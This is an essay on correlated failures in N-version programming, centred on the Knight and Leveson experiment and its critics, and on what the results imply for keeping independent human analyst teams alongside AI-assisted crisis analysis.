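# Correlated failures in N-version programming and the independence of human and AI-assisted analysis

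## Redundant channels and what independent errors would buy

N-version programming is a method of making software more reliable. Several teams each write a program to do the same job, the programs run side by side on the same inputs, and the system takes the answer that most of them give. Its advocates in the 1970s and 1980s hoped that teams working separately would make different errors, so that voting would remove nearly all of the errors. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this and reported in 1986 that separately written programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

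Their finding bears on a choice governments now face about AI. An intelligence service that uses AI to analyse a military or nuclear crisis can keep a team of human analysts who reach their own judgement without using AI or seeing its output. The correction rate is the share of the AI's errors that this team would catch, meaning the questions the AI gets wrong and the team gets right. It depends on how good the analysts are and on whether they go wrong on the same questions as the AI.

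### Proposals for a human check on AI analysis

Good measurements of this kind are scarce in intelligence work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for analysing public information, describes human oversight as the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible practice. One question it lists as unaddressed is when human review catches AI errors and when it merely approves them. The only directly relevant evidence it cites is a test in which expert reviewers judged deceptive cyber-threat reports genuine as often as they did authentic ones, but the sample of ten is too small to settle much. CIA analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled insights, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*.

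The case for some check is easier to make. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that when military AI systems analyse intelligence and rank courses of action for commanders, their recommendations are hard to verify independently if time is short.

The usual remedy puts the human inside the AI workflow. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, asks operators to evaluate AI outputs and to review them deliberately as systems gain autonomy. Those operators start from the AI's answer, so they do not reach one independently. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggests the reverse, in which people decide and an AI assistant argues against their preferred strategy or offers options they have missed.

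Debora Pfaff of the US National Intelligence University comes closest to proposing a separate human check. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), a research note in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, she worries that analysts under time pressure accept AI-written content uncritically. She recommends that agencies enforce mechanisms for dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis, and that they use several AI models together with human judgement so that analysts do not all reach the same conclusions.

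The nearest existing institution is the military red team, a group assigned to challenge its own side's plans and assumptions. The US Army founded a red-teaming school in 2004, and joint doctrine later encouraged commanders to use red teams for independent review, but the school closed in 2021 without a designated successor, according to the defence site War on the Rocks.

Pfaff does not ask for a team that works without AI or mention N-version programming. Applying the software results to such a team is an inference across fields that nobody appears to have published. To cover both fields, a channel here means any complete route from inputs to an answer, whether a program, a team of analysts or a team using AI. Analysts who work without AI form an unaided human channel.

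### How N-version programming works

Engineers had long made hardware reliable by running three copies of a component together, so that if one broke, the other two would outvote it. This works against wear, because physical parts tend to break at different moments, but not against a design mistake, which every copy shares. The engineer Elmendorf suggested a software counterpart in 1972, and Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen developed it at the University of California, Los Angeles, in papers published in 1977 and 1978.

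The underlying idea is much older. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, credit Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating machines, as probably the first to advocate using two computers, which then meant people who did calculations. The best-known version of the advice is in *The Calculating Engine* (1834), an article about Babbage's machine by the science writer Dionysius Lardner in the *Edinburgh Review*. Lardner wrote that the surest check on a calculation is to have separate people do it, and that the check is stronger still if they use different methods.

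In an N-version system, separate teams each write a program, called a version, from the same specification of what it must do. All the versions run on every input. At agreed points an adjudicator, here another program, collects their outputs and passes on one, normally the majority answer if there is one. With three versions, any one can be wrong without affecting the result.

The teams do not communicate directly, but Littlewood and colleagues point out that some contact remains. When a team finds an error in the specification, it reports it, and the project managers send a correction to all the teams. Managers may let each team choose its own methods and rely on ordinary differences between people to produce different mistakes. Or they may require different programming languages and tools, a policy called forced diversity.

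Airbus used separately developed software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 families, and several railways used it in signalling. Boeing decided against it for the 777, reasoning that keeping the teams apart would restrict the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements.

### Faults, failures and cases

A case is one input, or one question, put to every channel. A failure is a wrong answer on a particular case, and a fault is the defect that causes it. Suppose a program mishandles leap years and fails only on 29 February. The fault is still there all year. Reasoning can contain faults too. An analyst who assumes that an adversary's large exercises are always just exercises may be right for years before a case comes up where the assumption is false.

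A program that fails on a case will generally keep failing on it until somebody removes the fault. Failure is still a matter of chance because nobody knows in advance which cases will come up. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a program's probability of failure is the total probability of all the cases on which it fails.

Identical copies of a program don't help for the same reason. Given the same case, they all succeed or all fail. Copies help only when they run under slightly different conditions. Tandem's fault-tolerant computers ran two copies of the same software loosely in step, so the two were rarely in exactly the same state. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records in which this arrangement survived 82% of the failures caused by software. Protecting against a fault that depends only on the case itself requires a different program.

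### Separate development and statistical independence

Writers on this subject use "independent" in two senses. Separate development means that the teams worked apart and did not communicate. Statistical independence means that knowing one channel failed on a case does not change the chance that another failed on it. Littlewood and colleagues note that only this second sense has a formal definition. Bishop (1995) states it in *Review of Software Design Diversity* as a product rule, in which the probability that programs A and B fail together is the product of their separate failure probabilities.

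Suppose two channels are tested on the same 1,000 cases and each fails on 100. If their failures are statistically independent, both will fail on about 10 cases. If they always fail together, the number is 100, and if their weaknesses lie in different places, it could be zero. A case on which two or more channels fail is a coincident failure. All three outcomes are possible even when the teams that built the channels never met. A manager can order separate development, but the only way to establish statistical independence is to run the channels on the same cases and count the coincident failures.

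Makers of mathematical tables had already found that separately published tables could share errors. Lardner describes six errors that appeared in thirteen sets of logarithm tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, in others from Paris, Berlin, Florence and elsewhere, and in a Chinese set. The tables were not independent, because copying had carried the errors into all of them from one Dutch book of 1628.

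His account of a star catalogue is more troubling, because two people computed it separately for the Astronomical Society and got wrong positions for one star that were identical in every figure. A careful examiner missed the error. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected a mistake and recomputed the position, but at first he got the same wrong number. Gaspard de Prony, who directed the great French tables of the 1790s, found many times that three or more of his human computers had returned the same wrong result. In a letter on producing tables by machine, Babbage also warned about shared sources, writing that "independent computers using the same tables will agree in the same errors".

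In 1985 Avizienis wrote that "the independence of programming efforts will assure a low probability" of similar errors that lead the vote to a wrong decision, and he called this the fundamental conjecture of N-version programming. His case for the approach depended heavily on it. In 1984 he had suggested that versions that had skipped the usual verification testing might, in combination, cost less and be more reliable.

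In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson object that the conjecture does not define how low a "low probability" is, so no test could refute it. They therefore tested the more precise claim of statistical independence, which some engineers had assumed when predicting the reliability of N-version systems, and rejected it based on their data.

### What three independent channels would buy

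The attraction of independence is arithmetical. Suppose three channels each give a wrong answer on 10% of cases, and write p for 0.1. The majority is wrong if exactly two channels are wrong or if all three are. The chance that a particular pair is wrong while the remaining channel is right is p × p × (1 − p), or 0.009. There are three possible pairs, which makes 0.027. The chance that all three are wrong is p³, or 0.001. Together:

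P(majority wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

If three channels fail independently, each on 10% of cases, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of cases. If they always fail together, the vote is wrong on 10% of cases, the same as one channel alone.

The size of the gain depends heavily on how often a single channel is wrong.

| One channel wrong | Majority of three wrong, if failures are independent | Share of errors the vote removes |
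|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 97% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 72% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 28% |
| 50% | 50% | none |

When each channel is wrong more than 50% of the time, voting raises the error rate. Voting therefore helps most when the channels are already good. A crisis that confuses everybody falls near the bottom of the table, where voting helps little or does harm, even if the errors are independent.

Partial overlap takes away much of the gain. If p is still 10%, but half of each channel's errors (5% of all cases) fall where all three channels fail and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong on about 5.8% of cases. Five of those percentage points come from the shared failures, and adding more channels that fail on the same cases would not remove them.

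Shared failures do proportionally more damage in very reliable systems. If three independent versions each fail once in 1,000 cases, a majority vote among them would fail about 3 times in a million. If a tenth of each version's failures were common to all three, the vote would fail about 100 times in a million.

Engineers also wanted independence because it would reduce the testing needed to show that a system is reliable. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that showing with 99% confidence that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 cases takes about 4,600 test cases without a failure, and that each tenfold improvement takes ten times as many, so one failure in a million would take about 4.6 million. If two versions failed independently and each had been tested to one in 1,000, their failure rates could be multiplied, and they would fail together about once in a million cases after roughly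 9,200 test runs in all. Without independence, the multiplication isn't justified.

### Two channels and the adjudicator

A human team kept alongside an AI system makes two channels, which can reveal an error by disagreeing but cannot outvote it. In 1821 Babbage and the astronomer John Herschel were checking astronomical tables that two human computers had worked out separately. According to *Automatic Computation*, the discrepancies so dismayed Babbage that he wished aloud that steam had done the calculations. Each discrepancy showed that at least one of the two figures was wrong, but finding out which required redoing the calculation.

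In some systems, detecting an error is enough. Bishop describes the fail-safe pair, common in shutdown systems, in which any disagreement between two channels triggers the safe action. The pair is dangerous only if both channels are faulty, so its risk can be as little as a third of that of three channels with a vote. This design requires a safe action, such as shutting down a reactor. A government deciding whether an incoming attack is real has no equivalent, because standing down and responding can each be catastrophic.

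When the AI and the human team disagree, somebody must choose between their answers, and in a crisis that person is the decision-maker. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions each is wrong in 10% of cases, independently of the other. Both are right in 81% of cases, both are wrong in 1%, and they disagree in the other 18%. A decision-maker who settles disagreements by tossing a coin gets half of that 18% wrong, and adding the 1% gives a final error rate of 10%, the same as either channel alone. One who picks the right side four times in five lowers the rate to 4.6%. Even when errors are fully independent, then, the benefit of the second channel depends entirely on how well the decision-maker can tell which side is right.

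Software engineers can sometimes supply that ability with a design called the recovery block, in which a program's output must pass an acceptance test and a different version takes over if it fails. Crisis analysts can seldom test their advice this way before events show whether it was right. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a wargame in which a human-led national security council and an AI council played the same crisis. The team playing China attacked the Kinmen and Matsu islands when it faced the AI council, which signalled that it wanted to minimise confrontation, and backed down against the human-led council, which seemed more willing to act aggressively. A wargame is weak evidence about which council's advice was better, and a president who received both sets of advice in a real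 crisis would have even less evidence.

In the example above, the two channels agree on 82% of cases, and when they agree they are wrong about 1.2% of the time. If they always failed together, they would agree on every case, and their shared answer would be wrong 10% of the time. A decision-maker who sees the channels agree on a case can't tell from that agreement which situation they are in. CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study commissioned by the UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, found that decision-makers were more prepared to trust AI-enriched intelligence when non-AI sources corroborated it. That extra trust is justified only to the extent that the two sources do not fail on the same cases.

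## The Knight and Leveson experiment

Before 1985, nobody had counted coincident failures in a way that allowed a statistical conclusion. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two earlier experiments in which the researchers assumed independence. They accepted an answer as correct when the two programs agreed, so they would have missed any error that both programs made. Other researchers had found shared faults but could not measure their effect. John Kelly and Avizienis reported 21 related faults in one experiment, and J. R. Taylor reported common faults in about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe.

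Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, designed a larger experiment solely to test statistical independence rigorously. They presented the first results in July 1985 and published the full paper in January 1986. In *A Second Generation Experiment in Fault-Tolerant Software*, a report to NASA, which paid for part of the work, Knight (1986) wrote that they had not tried to measure how much N-version programming improves reliability.

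### The launch problem

Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. Its input was up to 100 points on a plane, representing radar echoes, and a set of parameters. It first had to evaluate fifteen "launch interceptor conditions", most of which are small geometry problems. For example, one condition holds if at least one pair of consecutive points is further apart than a given length, and another holds if at least one set of three consecutive points does not fit inside a circle of a given radius.

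The program then combined the conditions in pairs. For each pair, an input table specified whether both conditions had to hold, whether one was enough, or whether the pair did not matter. The results filled a 15-by-15 grid. The program derived one true-or-false value per row of the grid and sent the launch signal only if all fifteen values were true. Each case therefore had 241 outputs, made up of 225 grid entries, 15 row values and the launch decision.

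Reliability researchers already knew the programming problem, which Dunham and Lauterbach (1988), in *An Experiment in Software Reliability*, trace to a 1973 study by the company TRW. The Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina later had professional programmers write three versions for NASA, and its staff found unexpected ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson used that experience to rewrite the specification before their own programmers saw it. This matters for explaining why versions failed together, because an ambiguity in a shared specification can mislead every team at once. Knight and Leveson also left out all guidance on algorithms, to give the programmers as much freedom as possible to solve the problem in different ways.

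### The programmers and their isolation

The programmers were 27 students in graduate and senior undergraduate computer science classes, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine. Each wrote one version in Pascal. Of the 26 who returned a questionnaire, 14 were working towards a bachelor's degree, eight towards a master's and four towards a doctorate. Most had worked as programmers for only a few months, though two had more than five years' experience. On average they spent about 5 hours reading the specification, 16 designing and writing the program and 27 debugging it. The versions were 327 to 1,004 lines long.

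Knight and Leveson explained N-version programming to the students and told them not to discuss the project with one another. They did not restrict what the students could read. The problem requires some geometry, and they expected students to consult textbooks and perhaps mathematicians, as separate companies building the same product might. Students emailed questions about the specification and received written answers, because a casual spoken reply might have passed hints from one student to another. If a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, all the students received the answer.

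Knight and Leveson gave all the students the same function for comparing two numbers to six significant digits and told them to use it for every comparison. They did this because computers store most real numbers only approximately, so two correct programs that do the same arithmetic in a different order can get slightly different results. Such differences had caused trouble in the Research Triangle Institute's study.

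### From acceptance test to a million cases

Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs for debugging, and could also write their own tests. The program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 randomly generated cases. Knight and Leveson generated a new set for each version. If they had used a common set, any fault it exposed would have been removed from all the versions, and the experiment would have understated the number of shared faults.

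An acceptance test of 200 cases removes only faults that cause frequent failures. A version that fails on 1% of cases still has a 13% chance of passing, and one that fails on 0.1% has an 82% chance. Knight and Leveson later explained that they had kept the test small to avoid removing the faults they wanted to study. Few programs failed it, and those that did usually had a single fault.

They then ran all 27 versions on the same one million cases. They drew the radar points and parameters at random from a distribution that Boeing engineers considered realistic for the application. Each coordinate ranged from −40 to 40, rounded to the nearest tenth (Knight 1987, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*). The tests ran on fifteen computers at Virginia and at NASA's Langley Research Center between May and September 1984. Each case represented an unusual event on the radar, since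 most successive scans look nearly the same. If a working system encountered such an event every ten minutes, a million of them would equal about twenty years of service.

Knight and Leveson judged the outputs by comparing them with those of a twenty-eighth program, which they called the gold program. It came from the Research Triangle Institute, where it had already run on several million cases. They translated it into Pascal and then reviewed it line by line. They accepted that it might share an undetected fault with all 27 versions. If it did, they would have counted a failure of every version as a success, and the true number of coincident failures would be higher than the number they reported. It is unlikely that the gold program was wrong where the students' versions were right, because six versions matched it on every output of every case.

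A version failed on a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the gold program's. A version could make the right launch decision and still fail because of one wrong entry in the grid. Two versions could also fail on the same case because of errors in different outputs.

### How often versions failed, alone and together

Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. The worst, version 22, failed on 9,656 cases, or just under 1%. The versions averaged about 700 failures per million cases. The students had expected worse. Of the 21 who estimated their own program's reliability, eleven put it at 95% or lower.

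Twenty-one versions therefore failed at least once. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), the recent repetition of the experiment with AI, gives the number as 24, but the original table shows 21.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. Exactly two failed on 551 of these, three on 343, and four on 242. Larger joint failures were rarer, but eight of the 27 versions failed at once on two cases, which Knight and Leveson found surprising.

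### The test of independence

Knight and Leveson used the failure rates of the individual versions to calculate how many coincident failures chance would produce, for comparison with the 1,255 observed. They assumed that each version's probability of failure was the same on every case, which they thought reasonable because they had drawn the cases at random and knew of no faults beforehand.

Write p₁ for the failure rate of version 1, p₂ for that of version 2, and so on up to p₂₇. Version 22, for example, has a rate of 0.009656, so it is right with probability 0.990344. Under independence, the probability that every version is right on a given case is the product of 27 such figures:

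P(none fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇) = 0.981165

The probability that one particular version fails and all the others are right is its own failure rate multiplied by the other 26 success rates. Adding this up over the 27 versions gives the probability that exactly one fails:

P(exactly one fails) = 0.018708

On every remaining case, at least two versions fail:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − 0.981165 − 0.018708 = 0.000127

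Independence therefore predicts about 127 coincident failures in a million cases. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post on software engineering data, reaches the same figure. The observed number is about ten times as large, and the gap widens when more versions are involved.

| Versions failing on the same case | Cases expected under independence | Cases observed |
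|---|---|---|
| None | 981,165 | 983,539 |
| One | 18,708 | 15,206 |
| Two | 126 | 551 |
| Three or more | fewer than 1 | 704 |

Both columns total 18,962 failures. In the experiment the failures were bunched, so there were more cases on which no version failed, fewer on which one version failed alone, and hundreds on which three or more failed together. The lower half of the table is the part that matters for N-version programming, because two failures are enough to defeat a vote among three versions.

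To judge whether chance could explain the difference, Knight and Leveson used a standard test. If coincident failures occur with probability P on each of n cases, their number will vary around nP with a standard deviation of √(nP(1 − P)). Here nP is 126.8 and the standard deviation is 11.3. The test statistic z is the number of standard deviations between what they observed, K, and what independence predicts:

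z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)) = (1,255 − 126.8) / 11.3 ≈ 100

Their published value is 100.51, which corresponds to an expected number of about 126. The small difference probably comes from rounding. A z above 2.33 rejects independence at the 99% confidence level. The formula uses an approximation that can mislead when failures are rare, but The Shape of Code notes that this makes no difference when the gap is so large.

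A z of 100 means that chance cannot plausibly explain the overlap. It does not mean that the versions nearly always failed together, because z also grows with the number of cases. If Knight and Leveson had run only 10,000 cases and found the same proportions, z would have been about 10, but the ratio of observed to expected coincident failures, roughly ten to one, and the share of failures that coincided would not have changed. Of the 18,962 individual failures, 3,756, or about a fifth, occurred on cases where at least one other version also failed. Under independence, the share would have been a little over 1%.

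### One pair of versions

The average conceals pairs that overlapped almost completely. Version 8, written at Virginia, failed on 323 cases. Version 20, written at Irvine, failed on 936. If the two were independent, the number of shared failures in a million cases would be:

1,000,000 × 0.000323 × 0.000936 ≈ 0.3

Versions 8 and 20 failed together on 323 cases, which included every case that version 8 got wrong. Multiplying their separate failure rates would have predicted a shared failure about once in three million cases, but they failed together about once in three thousand. Version 20 would have caught none of version 8's errors, although it was right on 99.9% of all cases and its author worked on the other side of the continent.

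The error correlation, or phi, is a common summary of such overlap. It is 0 when two channels fail independently and 1 when they fail on exactly the same cases. For versions 8 and 20 it is 0.59, short of 1 because version 20 also failed on 613 cases that version 8 got right. Its practical meaning therefore depends on which version is checking the other, since version 8 would have caught about two-thirds of version 20's failures, while version 20 would have caught none of version 8's.

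Six of the Virginia versions and fifteen of the Irvine versions failed at least once, which makes 90 pairs with one version from each university. In 54 of those pairs, the two versions never failed on the same case. Independence predicts most of these zeros too, because two programs that each fail a few hundred times in a million would rarely fail on the same case. The shared failures beyond what independence predicts came mainly from a few versions, and about 90% of the overlap between the universities involved version 3 or version 8.

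Knight and Leveson compared versions across the two universities to check whether students with the same teachers had made the same mistakes. In their preliminary analysis, every common fault involved versions from both universities. Their counts also allow a rough comparison between pairs of versions from different universities and pairs from the same one. Pairs from different universities shared 1,773 failures, about 30 times the roughly 59 that independence predicts. Pairs from the same university shared 2,777, about 40 times the roughly 69 predicted. A few versions dominate both totals, so the difference between 30 and 40 is not good evidence that a common classroom made things worse. Even if the difference were real, it would mean that 3,000 miles of separation removed only a small part of the overlap.

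### The faults behind the failures

The statistical test treats the programs as black boxes, since the reason two versions fail together does not matter for a system in use. Afterwards, Knight and Leveson examined the code and traced the failures to 45 faults. The number of faults in a version was a poor guide to how often it failed. Version 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, while version 22 had three and failed 9,656 times.

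Some faults were ordinary slips. One programmer forgot to assign a result along one path through a function, so the function returned whatever was in that part of memory, which caused 607 failures. Another used the wrong index in a list of points, so the program combined the horizontal position of one point with the vertical position of another. This fault caused only 1,297 failures in a million cases, although it looks like a gross error.

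Such faults can survive testing because each causes failures only in a limited region of the possible inputs. Knight and his colleague Paul Ammann mapped some of these regions by varying two coordinates and holding all other inputs fixed. In the regions they mapped, the program failed at every point inside the boundary. The regions varied so much in size that test points 0.2 apart showed the shape of one, while another required points a millionth apart.

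About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson describe two of these in detail.

The first concerns a launch condition that holds if three points form an angle that differs from 180 degrees by more than a set amount. Four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines of the angles instead of the angles. This would work with perfect arithmetic, because two different angles between 0 and 180 degrees always have different cosines. But the comparison used only six significant digits, and near 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes as the angle changes. An angle of 180 degrees is 3.14159 in radians and one of 179.97 degrees is 3.14107, so the comparison function treats them as different. Their cosines are −1 and −0.99999986, which are the same to six digits. In borderline cases like this, the four versions disagreed with the gold program.

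This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made two or more of them fail on the same case only eight times. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that when versions compare the results of finite-precision calculations, nothing can guarantee that their answers will be consistent, even if the versions have no such faults.

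The second fault arose in checking whether three points lie on a line. One way to check is to treat one of the points as the corner of an angle and measure the angle between the other two. The angle is 0 degrees if both of the others lie in the same direction and 180 degrees if the corner point lies between them. More than one programmer tested for 0 and forgot 180. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, because the rest of each program used the result differently. The first version also failed on all 37 of those cases. If the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.01.

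Knight and Leveson attribute the cosine fault to a poor grasp of how computers handle real numbers, and the straight-line fault to an incomplete list of the possible cases. They judged that none of the common faults came from ambiguity, inconsistency or omission in the specification, which they had prepared with care and which earlier programmers had already used. However, they wrote the final version of that document themselves, and Ron and colleagues, who gave the same document to AI coding agents, trace most of the agents' errors to weaknesses in it. The two examples are still convincing, since clearer requirements would not have told a programmer that cosines lose precision near 180 degrees.

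Knight and Leveson suggested two explanations, other than the specification, for why people working separately made the same mistakes. The first is that some parts of any problem are harder than others. The questionnaires gave this some support, because the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts had been most difficult. The second is a selection effect: programmers may make many different mistakes, but compilers and testing catch the individual ones and leave the subtle misconceptions that people share. The published data cannot separate these explanations, because the versions entered the experiment only after the students had debugged them.

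Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that some programmers had made logically equivalent errors, but that apparently different errors could also produce correlated failures. Certain unusual inputs caused difficulty in several parts of the solution, so two programs could fail on the same input because of faults in completely unrelated parts of the code. Finding no mistake in common between two programs therefore does not show that they will fail independently. The analysis also led them to doubt that minor changes in how the programmers worked would do much to reduce correlated failures.

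### What Knight and Leveson concluded

Knight and Leveson formally conclude only that the assumption of independence, which they call "fundamental to some analyses of N-version programming", does not hold for the particular problem they set. They reject the model based on that assumption at the 99% confidence level. In their later reply to critics, they insist that this was their only conclusion.

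Knight and Leveson made one recommendation, which was to defer using N-version programming in crucial systems whose reliability engineers had calculated by assuming independent failures, until more evidence was available. They objected to relying on a reliability figure that nobody had justified, and explicitly denied that their result showed that N-version programming was useless or that nobody should use it.

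Knight and Leveson wrote that their result "may or may not extend to other programs" and called for further experiments. They acknowledged that their programs were much smaller than most real-time systems, which can run to millions of lines, and that a small program cannot reveal the many faults found in the connections between a large system's components. They still thought the size defensible, because few projects could afford to write an entire large system several times, and most would probably duplicate only the most critical functions.

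Knight and Leveson thought their use of students was another limitation, but a small one. Many of the students had returned to university after working as professional programmers. The most experienced real-time programmer had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, and that programmer's version contained several faults in common with others. One case cannot show that a team of professionals would have had as many faults in common, and critics of the method later raised this and other objections.

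Knight and Leveson did not rule out that N-version programming could reach a required level of reliability with more versions, but engineers would need to calculate the benefit from a model that allows for coincident failures. In their experiment, no more than eight of the 27 versions failed on the same test case, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right every time, though few projects could pay for that many versions.

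Knight and Leveson were more doubtful about leaving diversity to chance. Separate development had produced programs with common faults in their experiment and in others, and they suspected that this was likely to continue. They pointed out that hardware engineers look for ways in which all the copies could fail together and change the designs to remove them, rather than just commissioning several designs and hoping that the weaknesses differ. They suggested that software might need an equivalent method, which they did not expect to be simple.

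## Objections, repeat experiments and the gains that remain

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked the Knight and Leveson result in papers and talks in the late 1980s. They argued that it reflected careless student work, and that N-version programming as UCLA practised it would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. If they were right, correlated failures came from poor discipline, and a well-run project could still expect its versions to fail almost independently.

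Knight and Leveson replied nearly five years after first presenting their results, quoting the criticisms and answering each one. They complained that none of the critical papers had appeared in a refereed journal or in a forum where they could respond.

### The critics' case and the replies

Avizienis called the 1986 development process casual, and Joseph objected that the programmers had followed no required standards. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the definition of N-version programming in Avizienis's own papers of 1977 and 1985, which was to write several versions independently. They had let the students use any method they liked rather than requiring everyone to use the same one. The programs were not poor either, since they failed on an average of 0.07% of cases, compared with 27% in Kelly's earlier UCLA experiment. However, Kelly may have picked his 100 test cases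 to be difficult.

The objection that the versions were of poor quality mostly concerns how often they fail, but the dispute was about whether they fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, imitated a better development process by deleting the least reliable of the 27 versions one at a time. With the ten worst gone, the remaining 17 failed on average 58 times in a million cases, and a majority vote among three of them failed about once in a million. That is about 100 times as often as the one failure in a hundred million that independence would predict, compared with about 25 times as often for the full set. Better versions made the vote more reliable but widened the gap between its actual failure rate and the rate independence predicts, though the figures for the smaller set rest on few failures.

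Joseph also said that an acceptance test of 200 random cases was unacceptable for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed, but said that the test only decided which programs entered the experiment, after the programmers had done their own testing. They doubted that heavier testing would restore independence, because people who write tests are likely to share the programmers' misconceptions. Some evidence supports them. Bishop describes a German experiment with reactor shutdown programs in which the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found overall, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. The testing removed most of the other faults but left most of those caused by the specification, which the programmers shared.

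Very heavy testing can still reduce coincident failures by removing nearly all the faults that could cause them. Bishop also reports a later flight-control experiment, by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, in which 11 of 12 versions had no known faults after a second acceptance test.

Avizienis and Lyu contrasted the Virginia and Irvine students, who worked alone on a class project, with their own students, who worked in pairs for twelve weeks on full-time pay. Knight and Leveson could not see why pay or the time of year would make people's mistakes less alike. They thought professionals might even fail together more often than students, whose errors are probably more random. Bishop describes a test in which experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program. The researchers found seven faults in the three programs. All seven came from the specification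 rather than the design, and two of them appeared in two versions each.

The critics had a stronger case in calling the launch problem small. Its specification was six pages long and one student solved it in 327 lines, while the UCLA flight-control problem had a 64-page specification and took at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson replied that both were tiny by industrial standards, in which a medium-sized program has 50,000 to 100,000 lines. They said the UCLA specification was long because it dictated algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ. Avizienis's own team had conceded that it had overspecified part of the logic.

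Bishop gives a better reason to doubt that the launch problem is typical. Its specification joins many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition stays hidden whenever another condition is true. The same inputs hide or expose errors in every version, which makes failures coincide even when the errors are unrelated. He estimates that this could raise coincident failures to between ten and a hundred times the level expected under independence, and suggests that the problem may be close to a worst case. This limits how far the size of the 1986 effect can be generalised to other programs, but it is not evidence that bad practice caused the effect.

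The charge of lax isolation would have been the most damaging, because programmers who talk to each other can pass on mistakes. Avizienis complained that the papers did not document the isolation rules. Knight and Leveson answered that their paper did document them and that they had used the same protocol as UCLA. Contact between programmers also cannot easily explain the overlap in failures between the Virginia and Irvine versions.

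Joseph also argued that an N-version system fails only when several versions produce similar wrong answers, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any case on which a majority failed. They replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too, since otherwise a program that always aborted would be perfectly reliable. They also repeated the votes output by output and got identical results. Joseph's distinction matters where a system can stop safely when its versions disagree. It matters less in the launch problem, because each output is true or false, so two versions that are wrong about the same output must give the same wrong answer.

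Avizienis objected to calling Knight and Leveson's work an "experiment" because, he said, nobody could repeat the procedure. But they had published both the procedure and the specification, which Ron and colleagues later reused.

### Identical faults are the wrong thing to count

The critics' main evidence was a count of faults in the UCLA flight-control experiment, in which Avizienis, Lyu and Schütz had teams write six versions, each in a different programming language. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Later tests uncovered five more faults, including one identical pair, and code inspection found another six, all different. Avizienis and Lyu concluded that their results disagreed with those of Knight and Leveson, and Kelly wrote that the independence assumption could hold under best practice.

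Knight and Leveson found no sign that anyone had tested the UCLA versions for independence. An adjudicator compares outputs, and a list of faults does not show on which cases the programs fail. Suppose two programs have one fault in common and nine that differ. The shared fault hardly matters if it causes a failure once in a billion cases, but if it causes most of the failures of both programs, a vote that relies on either one to correct the other will usually go wrong. As Brilliant and colleagues had shown with the launch programs, two programs can also fail together when they have no fault in common.

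The UCLA teams also found many of their faults by comparing the versions, which cannot expose an error present in every version. Knight and Leveson thought the designs were so similar that the small number of identical faults was no surprise.

Early fault counts were just as reassuring in a larger experiment sponsored by NASA. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that system testing found 61 distinct faults in the 20 versions, and that fewer than 12% of them showed any positive correlation. Most of the faults that several versions shared were trivial and easy to detect. The researchers then ran the finished versions on the same cases and counted failures.

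### The NASA experiment

Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, studied 20 versions of an aerospace program that 60 programmers at four universities developed and certified. Knight and Kelly were among the paper's seven authors. The program estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors mounted in pairs on four sloping faces, and must keep working when some sensors fail.

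*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) reports that the versions went through 75 acceptance cases and 1,196 certification cases before the final run of more than 900,000. According to Knight and Leveson, the teams used a development method closely related to UCLA's, and the group still concluded that failures were not independent. This is the best answer to the charge that the process was casual.

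Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, give the counts.

| Versions failing on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| None | 845,268 |
| One | 53,933 |
| Two | 21,173 |
| Three to eight | 372 |

Two versions, one from UCLA and one from Illinois, produced well over 90% of all failures. Each was wrong on about 5% of cases, and both failed on the same case at least 20,000 times. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened about 2,400 times.

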